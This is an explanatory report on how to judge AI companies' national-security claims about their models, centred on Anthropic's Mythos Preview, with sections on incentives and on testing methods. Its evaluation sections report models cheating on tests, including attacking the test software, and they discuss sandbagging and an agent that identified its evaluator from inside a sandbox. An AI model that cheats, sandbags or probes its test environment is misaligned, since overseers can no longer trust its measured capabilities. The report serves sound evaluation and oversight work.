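# When AI companies say their own models matter for national security: testing the claims and overseeing what follows

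## What is a national-security claim about an AI model?

A national-security claim is a developer's public or private statement that its model's existence, release or theft would materially affect the security of a state. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the spread of such skill could have severe consequences for national security.

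National-security claims about AI are nearly always about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models read and write text and computer code, and with the right tools can work through long tasks without a person directing each step. US intelligence guidance, which the House Republican Policy Committee quotes in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ties the label "frontier" to performance on widely accepted public benchmarks (standardised tests) or similar assessments. A model can therefore lose the label when better ones arrive, even if it has not changed.

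A model can affect national security by existing, by being released or by being stolen. A model that never leaves its developer's servers may still matter to a state whose rivals have nothing like it. Release makes the model available to anyone who can pay, and theft gives a copy to someone who doesn't intend to follow the developer's rules. The effect can also be good, as when defenders use a model to repair flaws before attackers find them. Private statements also count as national-security claims, because officials may act on them. Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government.

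### Four claims in one sentence

Companies write statements like this invented one: "Our new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power grids, far better than any existing tool. In hostile hands it could black out a region, so we will give it only to vetted defenders." This statement contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The capability claim covers what the model can do, which here is to find and exploit flaws in grid software. If the company shows forty real flaws that the model found, that is good evidence that it can find them. Exploiting them is a different skill, because an exploit is working code that uses a flaw to crash a machine or take it over, and many flaws never yield one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report a case where Anthropic's model found a memory flaw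 in the software that keeps cloud customers' workloads apart, but could not build a working exploit from it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into pieces of an attack and join them together. The setting also matters, because a model that reads source code in an isolated test environment has an easier job than an intruder on a live network with people watching it.

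Suppose the model can do both. The margin claim, "far better than any existing tool", is about how much the model adds to what attackers or defenders could already do, and the count of forty flaws doesn't measure that. If a free fuzzer (a program that feeds software millions of random inputs and watches for crashes) would have found thirty-eight of them, the model has added two. The margin depends on the baseline, which the company usually picks. Carlini and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with Anthropic's own earlier models. Those comparisons measure progress inside one company, which is only loosely related to the advantage a foreign intelligence service would gain over its present staff and tools. Their example of a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is more relevant evidence, since years of fuzzing and human review had missed it.

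In work on chemical and biological weapons, the usual word for this margin is "uplift", which FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, explains as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Uplift depends on the user, because a novice may learn a great deal from a model that adds nothing to what a weapons chemist knows. The article describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed partly to study how much help a novice could get. The best models correctly answered roughly 67% of the dual-use questions (those whose answers could serve good or bad ends). That figure measures capability, which is easy to confuse with uplift. Measuring uplift would require comparing what people achieve with and without the model.

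Margins also shrink as rivals catch up. Within two months of Anthropic's announcement, Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos Preview. If that description was right, the margin from withholding Mythos Preview had shrunk since April, but the claim about its capabilities was unaffected.

The consequence claim in the invented sentence is the blackout. For a blackout to happen, an attacker must get hold of the model, want to cut the power, reach the control systems and defeat operators who can patch or disconnect their equipment. Almost all of this depends on things other than the model, so testing the model can't settle whether a blackout would happen. Even the number of new flaws a model finds is a weak guide to damage. Zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, draw the most attention. But Xiao, Abbott and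 colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a large share of real-world harm comes from N-days, which are public flaws with an available patch that many users have not yet installed. Attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw. A region's safety may depend more on how quickly its utilities install updates than on how many zero-days a model can find.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Carlini and colleagues expect a rough transition but think defenders will eventually benefit more, as they did with fuzzers, which people had first feared would help attackers. Someone could accept all their capability and margin figures and still disagree about how long the rough period will last, or whether it will happen at all.

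The remaining claim is the remedy claim, which is about what should be done. Here, it is that the company should give the model only to vetted defenders. Even if the forecast of harm is correct, the company has other options. It could build safeguards that block dangerous requests and then sell the model widely, or hold it back for a few months while the worst flaws get patched. Restricting access leaves a small utility outside the chosen group to defend itself without the model, and it achieves little if a rival is about to release something just as good.

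The proposed remedies also vary widely in scope. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but in its announcement it also called the new capabilities another reason why the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Thousands of software flaws may well justify limited access. But the case for a decisive lead depends on how states behave and how long leads last, and the flaws are very little evidence about either.

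In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to organisations it has chosen, while in a staged release it widens access group by group, possibly ending with the public. Anthropic began with its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Writing on launch day, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company's stated reason was to let the software industry prepare. By October, Anthropic had moved to three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

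### What sets it apart from safety, marketing and intelligence claims

Companies and governments make other statements that sound similar but differ in who makes them, who holds the evidence and who bears the consequences if they are wrong.

| Kind of claim | Who speaks | Who holds the evidence | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security claim | The developer | Mostly the developer, sometimes a government tester | The public, and defenders without access; the developer only in part |
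| Product-safety claim | The maker | The maker, regulators, and anyone who buys and tests the product | Users and bystanders; the maker through recalls and lawsuits |
| Marketing claim | The seller | The seller at first, then every customer | Mainly the customer |
| Government threat assessment | An intelligence agency | The agency, largely in secret | The public and the state |

A company making a product-safety claim normally says that the danger is low, and outsiders have ways to check. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with cars, which a US agency drives into walls with dummies inside. The agency shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI has no equivalent. The closest thing is the system card, in which a developer reports its own tests of a model and decides what to include. A national-security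 claim also raises the opposite suspicion, that the developer is exaggerating the danger. People expect manufacturers to play down the danger of their products, and have much less practice judging one that plays it up.

Marketing is harder to separate from national-security claims, because the two often appear in the same document. Alongside its warning, Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks, and listed the price participants would pay after their free credits ran out. Claims about coding scores are ordinary marketing, and customers who are disappointed by a model can stop paying for it. But when a company withholds a model, nobody outside the chosen group can try it, so this check on exaggeration is missing for the models that the company says carry the highest stakes.

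A government threat assessment starts with adversaries and examines what they have, what they want and what they can already do. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for example, the president told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten US security. A developer starts with its own model, whose capability it can measure in its laboratory. But it seldom knows what a hostile service can do today, which is half of the margin claim, or what that service intends, which is much of the consequence claim. Companies' evidence is therefore strongest for claims about capability, at the start of the chain, while the statements that make headlines are mostly about consequences, at the end.

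### Who tests the models, and who may see the results

Three government bodies appear often in this report. One is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and publishes some of its results. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

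Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page from its parent institute, NIST. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader.

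The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The distinction matters because the NSA's director decides, through a classified testing process, which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

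Classification is the government's formal system for keeping information secret. The executive order on classification, as published by GovInfo, sets three levels based on how much damage disclosure could do. "Top Secret" applies to information whose release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Under the order, officials should not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, but the order creates no right to enforce that instruction in court.

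A security clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines a clearance as a finding that a person is eligible for such access, and the 2016 edition adds that the person must also show a need to know the specific material. So an independent expert on AI testing may be unable to examine a classified test of an AI model, and so may a cleared official in another department.

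### Why these claims are hard to check

The developer holds most of the evidence for a national-security claim and has a stake in whether officials believe it. If they do, the company may gain prestige, contracts or favourable rules, or officials may restrict its product. This stake does not make the claim false, but it means that the developer's word is not a substitute for evidence. Publishing that evidence lets others check it, but can also cause the harm that the company is warning about. For example, a full description of an unpatched flaw in an operating system would help attackers as well as reviewers.

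Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws they had found because those flaws still lacked a patch, and they admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They partly addressed the problem by publishing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from files) of various reports they were holding back. They promised to replace each hash with the report itself within 135 days of telling the software's owners about the flaw. Once a report is published, readers can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had that exact file in April. Until then, the hash doesn't help them judge whether the flaw is serious or whether thousands more exist.

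Good tests also need some secrecy to stay accurate. FedScoop reports that Scale AI kept DualChem's questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests and then score better than they should. Showing the questions to outsiders who ask for them would therefore spoil the test.

A government tester can solve part of this problem, since it can examine the model in private and has nothing to sell. The public benefits only if the tester reports what it found. Earlier agreements gave the US centre's parent institute access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, so secrecy law alone would not prevent their publication. But according to ABC News, CAISI has stopped publishing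 them, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

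## Why would a company say that its own product endangers a state, or keep quiet about it?

At the start of June 2026, about two months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put the expected proceeds at about $100 billion and the company's value at up to $2 trillion. A company preparing for such an offering has reasons to make its models sound powerful and other reasons to make them sound safe.

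### Reasons to make the claim

Some companies give these warnings because they believe them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. People who believe that might well give a warning that costs them money. But a sincere warning can still be wrong, because engineers can overrate a model they have spent a year building.

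A company may also disclose dangers for legal reasons. A US company that sells shares to the public must list the risks to its business in a prospectus called an S-1, and investors may sue over a serious risk that it left out. The company loses almost nothing by adding another paragraph of risks. Anthropic's S-1, which became public in October, has more than 90 pages of them, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, an IPO expert consulted for CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that long lists of risks are common. So the list is weak evidence about any particular model. Readers also disagreed about whether it was alarming. Nolan called it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public, while the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot"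 to sound like a normal company.

A reputation for responsibility is also worth money. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the supplier that seems more careful.

Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which interests customers and investors. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb, announces that they were about to drop it on you, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would need a different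 kind of release. Altman has interests of his own. By November he was instead questioning whether Anthropic's AI development was safe, and Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported his doubts just as Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares.

Government contracts are another motive. Officials who think AI will decide the balance of power between states are likely to buy more of it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have used talk of an arms race with China to hurry their models into military use. But this motive doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. Nolan reports that the company refused terms that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then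 told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company that cared only about federal contracts would probably have accepted the terms.

Security arguments can also produce rules that hurt competitors. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, as Stan (2026) notes in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. Such controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train rival models. Mandatory safety tests would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. But rules can also hurt the company that asks for them. Anthropic warned investors that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster, as Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause*.

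### Reasons to keep quiet

Suppose a company suspects that a model it is ready to sell could help attackers. If the company tells officials, they may ask for months of tests. A frontier model loses value quickly as rivals catch up, so a delay of a few months could use up much of the time when customers would pay most for it.

Officials may also restrict the model. In June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it and another model, Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the controls lasted until about the end of the month. In a statement carried by MLex (2026), Anthropic said the order followed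 a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On this account, Anthropic's own warnings didn't trigger the order. But a way around safeguards is alarming only if the model can do something dangerous without them, and Anthropic had been saying since April that its newest models had dangerous skills.

A public warning can also become evidence in court. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask what the developer knew beforehand, and a warning would help them show that it knew of the risk. (Liability for misleading the public is covered later.) Insurance may not help much with a very large claim. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

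Customers may leave as well. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead buyers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Two business customers account for about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so losing even one of them could seriously hurt the company. Zhou notes that future security rules could also stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China.

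A company can understate a danger without writing anything false, by testing a model lightly and accurately reporting that it found little. Outsiders can check a year later whether an alarming claim held up, but they can't list the warnings that companies decided not to give. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than understatement, and anyone who judges companies only by their false alarms will conclude that they always exaggerate.

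### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it takes no money or effort to make, doesn't commit the speaker to anything, and can't be checked by the listener. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 model that cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar things, and that it carries less as their interests move apart. For example, you learn more about a restaurant from a friend's recommendation than from its owner's.

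A costly signal is an action that is too burdensome for a pretender to copy. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. In that model, a degree can convince employers that a graduate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because able people find it easier to earn one. The degree wouldn't convince them if everyone found it equally hard to earn.

Withholding a model may not be a credible signal that it is extraordinary, because it may fail Spence's condition that a signal must cost a bluffer more than an honest company. A company with an extraordinary model gives up a lot of sales by withholding it. A company bluffing about an ordinary model gives up less, because few customers would have paid extra for it.

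The hashes that Anthropic's researchers published in April, with a deadline for revealing the reports behind them, work better. The company can easily meet the deadline if it has those reports. If it doesn't, it can't, and everyone will find out. Giving a sceptical outside tester full access to the model works the same way, since an honest company has much less to fear from the result than a dishonest one.

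### How much does withholding cost?

Even an honest company may lose little money by holding back a model, because it can still sell the model to chosen customers. Anthropic planned to do this with Mythos Preview once those customers' free credits ran out. Everyone else could still buy Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Computing capacity also affects how much revenue a company loses by withholding a model. Models run on specialised chips, and when chips are short, serving one model leaves less capacity for another. In an invented example, a company has 100 hours of chip time to sell each day. Customers will pay $5 an hour for its new model and $4 for its old one, and demand for either model would fill every hour. If the company releases the new model to everyone, it earns $500. If it sells 30 hours of the new model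 to chosen partners and fills the other 70 with the old one, it earns $430, so withholding costs it $70, or 14% of its revenue. But if the other customers refuse to buy the old model and the 70 hours go unused, the company earns only $150, and withholding costs it 70%.

Anthropic was probably closer to the cheap case in April. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed that month to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. It later agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI. These contracts are partly bets on future growth, but a company with many idle chips would have had less reason to sign them.

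The same contracts could make withholding a model more expensive in future. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Withholding a model might leave some of the new computing capacity idle once it arrives. Anthropic could absorb some losses, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi.

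Delaying a release also loses a company time, and Anthropic limited that loss by releasing Fable 5 two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) observed that the release came just over a week after the company's confidential IPO filing, and reported Anthropic's explanation that it now had more confidence in its guardrails. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to want more sales. The timing fits both explanations, so we can't use it to decide between them.

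Releasing a model to selected customers makes it riskier for a company to exaggerate what the model can do. Mythos Preview's first users included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, whose engineers would soon notice if the model were ordinary. Google and Amazon are not neutral judges, because they own Anthropic shares and sell it computing power. Still, Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

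### How much should a claim change your mind?

How much a company's claim should change your estimate depends on how often the company would make the claim even if it were false. In an example with invented numbers, you think there is a 20% chance that a company's new model has some dangerous capability before the company speaks. If the capability is real, the company will announce it 90% of the time. You are unsure how often it would make the same announcement if the capability were not real.

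In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the capability, and the company announces it for 180 of those. How often the company falsely announces it for the other 800 depends on how easily it can get away with doing so.

| Chance of announcing a capability that isn't real | True announcements | False announcements | Chance that an announced capability is real |
|---|---|---|---|
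| 60% | 180 | 480 | 180 ÷ 660 = about 27% |
| 30% | 180 | 240 | 180 ÷ 420 = about 43% |
| 5% | 180 | 40 | 180 ÷ 220 = about 82% |

The company says the same thing in every row. If it would bluff 60% of the time, its announcement barely changes your initial estimate of 20%. If it would bluff only 5% of the time, you should be fairly confident that the capability is real. How much weight the announcement deserves therefore depends on how strongly the company is deterred from making a false one, whether by courts, the loss of customers, an outside test or its own conscience.

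Even the 82% applies only to the capability claim, not to the margin or consequence claims.

Punishing companies for announcing a capability can make their warnings more believable, but it can also make their silence less reassuring. In the middle row, an announcement means a 43% chance that the capability is real, and a company that stays silent has the capability only about 3% of the time. This example assumes that an order like the one in June makes every company more cautious, so that they announce real capabilities only 50% of the time and imaginary ones 5% of the time. The chance that an announced capability is real then rises to 71%, and the chance that a silent company has the capability rises to about 12%.

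### Two arguments for suspicion

Scholars of defence policy have studied exaggerated warnings for decades. Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. A standard example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than other American agencies did. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The next year, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet long-range missile launchers with the help of satellite photographs, and it became clear that the United States was ahead.

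Those who control the evidence about a threat can exaggerate it more easily. Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that public debate had failed to correct the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq partly because the administration controlled the intelligence. A developer has similar control over the evidence about an unreleased model, which is one reason critics questioned Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview.

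But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make an alarming claim false, and calm estimates are sometimes wrong. In 1949, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Threat inflation is also much easier to identify afterwards, when better evidence is available.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain instead that AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering to support claims that nobody can verify. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting, so somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West base their view of who should decide on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He held that in a democracy, technologists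 should measure risks and the public's institutions should choose which ones to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without applying its standards. A company may promise that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. The strictest level on the engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows a safety system to fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. Officials who hear safety-engineering terms may assume that the usual standards apply, and approve a military system that doesn't meet them.

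The best reply is that a standard for reliable systems doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous in the wrong hands. An army that uses a model to help choose targets needs it to be right nearly every time, but a hacker can run the same model a thousand times and may need only one success. So a model can be much too unreliable for the army and still be very useful to the hacker. To find out whether a model is dangerous in this way, testers have to measure what it can do, which is the kind of test that Khlaaf and Myers West distrust. Some of the resulting claims are also easy to verify. When a company reports a specific flaw in the code of a public video library, any competent engineer can check it.

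This reply doesn't answer their point about who should decide. Engineers can measure how often a model produces a working exploit, but they have no special authority to decide whether a small water utility should go without the model to keep it from criminals. In April 2026, Anthropic made that choice for its own model without giving the utilities it left out a vote.

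## How can an outsider test such a claim?

Nobody can test the statement "our model endangers national security" as it stands, because no result would count against it. A tester first has to turn it into a statement that a test could show to be false, and set the passing mark in advance. The tester then needs access to the model with its safeguards on and off, and has to work hard to bring out its full ability. Next, the tester compares the model with other tools, and somebody else checks the results. Finally, the tester publishes whatever won't help attackers.

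### Write a claim that could fail

The invented company says its model can exploit flaws in power-grid software "far better than any existing tool". A testable version of that claim might read: "Given the source code of 20 programs that run power grids, and $10,000 of computing for each, our model will write working exploits for at least five. On the same budget, a standard fuzzer and the best freely downloadable model will each manage one at most." If the model exploits only three programs, it is less capable than the company claimed. If it exploits eight and the downloadable model exploits seven, it is as capable as claimed but not far better than existing tools.

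The UK AI Security Institute attaches conditions like these to its own results. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. But it limited the estimate to its own testing setup, tasks like those in its collection, and a per-task budget of 2.5 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Changing any of these conditions could change the success rate.

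The tester has to choose the passing mark before seeing any results, because afterwards everyone has a reason to move it. A company could call three exploits alarming, while a sceptic shown thirty could insist that only a hundred would matter. Companies' own safety policies rarely supply a usable mark. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe", with no way to measure them. The tester should also decide in advance how many attempts the model gets, and whether crashing a program counts as success or the model must take control of it.

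Without a threshold, a company can say "we cannot rule it out". This mostly describes the test, though it sounds like a finding about the model. Suppose a model fails at a task ten times out of ten. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). After 100 failures the limit drops to about 3%, and after 300 to about 1%. It never reaches zero, so a company can truthfully say this however much testing it does. The phrase may be a good reason to wait for better tests. To use it as evidence, an outsider needs to know how many times the model tried and what success rate would be dangerous.

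### Get the model and bring out its full ability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters to block whatever gets through. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could do, while a test with them off measures what a thief could do, or a customer who found a way around them. The tester needs both versions, because a poor result from the protected model could mean either that the model is weak or that the safeguards are strong. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people used AI models on hacking exercises. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped people with the safeguards on, which may be less than the models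 could have helped without them.

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools, letting it work over many steps, and allowing it plenty of attempts. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the most common cause is probably a token budget that is too small. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models kept getting further into a simulated attack as their budgets rose, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this many tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a criminal can easily afford either. The tester should therefore keep raising the budget until the results stop improving. If the money runs out first, the result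 is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would first have to recognise that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. This makes sandbagging more plausible, but it isn't evidence that any model has done it. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by removing names and other clues from the environment, although OpenClaw identified the institute despite some countermeasures. The institute has also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

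Models can look more capable than they are by cheating on tests. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. For example, a model may search the internet for the answer or attack the software that runs the test. Every model UK AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the rate at 14.1% of test runs for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

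Asking the models didn't reliably uncover cheating, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore reads the records of the runs by hand before publishing a capability result. This takes time, and it works best when the developer also shares the model's written reasoning. UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of part of its analysis.

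### Measure what the model can do

The cheapest capability test is a task suite, a collection of short exercises that a computer can mark. In UK AISI's cyber suite, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that normally take ten years of security experience. Every model gets the same tasks, so a suite is good for comparing models and tracking progress.

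A suite tests skills one at a time, though, and it stops being useful once the best models can solve nearly everything in it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models were already starting to outgrow UK AISI's suite. The answers may also have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

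Real attacks require many skills in sequence. Testers measure these with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws placed along a route to some goal. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The attacker must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones, so that a model that gets halfway earns partial credit. A range also needs a way to confirm that each step happened. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents a range that other researchers can use, which collects records of each run and verifies success from evidence.

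Ranges are usually easier than real networks. In UK AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A model that finishes one shows that it can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has access. UK AISI wrote that it therefore couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model may get stuck before it reaches the part the tester wanted to measure. On a range built around industrial equipment, for example, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

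Testers can avoid both contamination and artificial targets by asking the model to find new flaws in real software. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Some flaws are also easy to confirm. When a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a free tool called AddressSanitizer detects the error, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms when they used it on FFmpeg. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, so an expert has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

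Finding a flaw is several steps short of an attack. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a commercial testing firm with its own benchmark to promote, points out that the flawed code may not run in the version people use, or that an attacker may be unable to reach it. It adds that a bug hunt isn't repeatable. Results depend on luck and on which software the testers chose, and once they disclose a flaw, they can't use it as a fresh test for the next model. Bug hunts therefore provide strong evidence that a model can find flaws, but they are a poor way to rank it against other models.

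Even real software can be an unrealistic target if the testers switch off its defences. Anthropic tested Firefox exploits against a copy of one browser component, without the sandbox that would normally contain an attack. The exploits worked, but an attacker targeting a real Firefox user would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

### Measure what the model adds

The most convenient baseline for a margin claim is the developer's own previous model. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same tasks, tools and budget. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI gave some older models only 10 million tokens, so newer models can't be compared with them beyond that point.

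Open-weight models are a better baseline for judging danger because attackers can already download and modify them, and the developer can't withdraw them or watch how people use them. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a company that withholds a model gives defenders about half a year before attackers can download something similar. But UK AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

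Testers can easily exaggerate a new model's margin over the baseline by working harder to get good results from the new model. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the real margin may be slightly smaller than it measured. Tests can also understate the margin. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. That is a useful check, but a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced which program contains it.

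The next comparison is with existing tools. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source software, so anything the model finds there is something that earlier fuzzing missed. This comparison still isn't quite right, because a fuzzer might have found more with the extra money that Anthropic spent on the model. The fuzzer's extra budget should match the cost of the model's whole search, not just the successful run. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found their best-known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

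The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group does better only because it has better hackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that these trials are becoming more important as models approach the top scores on existing question sets.

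Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial for UK AISI at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish, and half of the participants had AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training. Most of the differences in completion weren't statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

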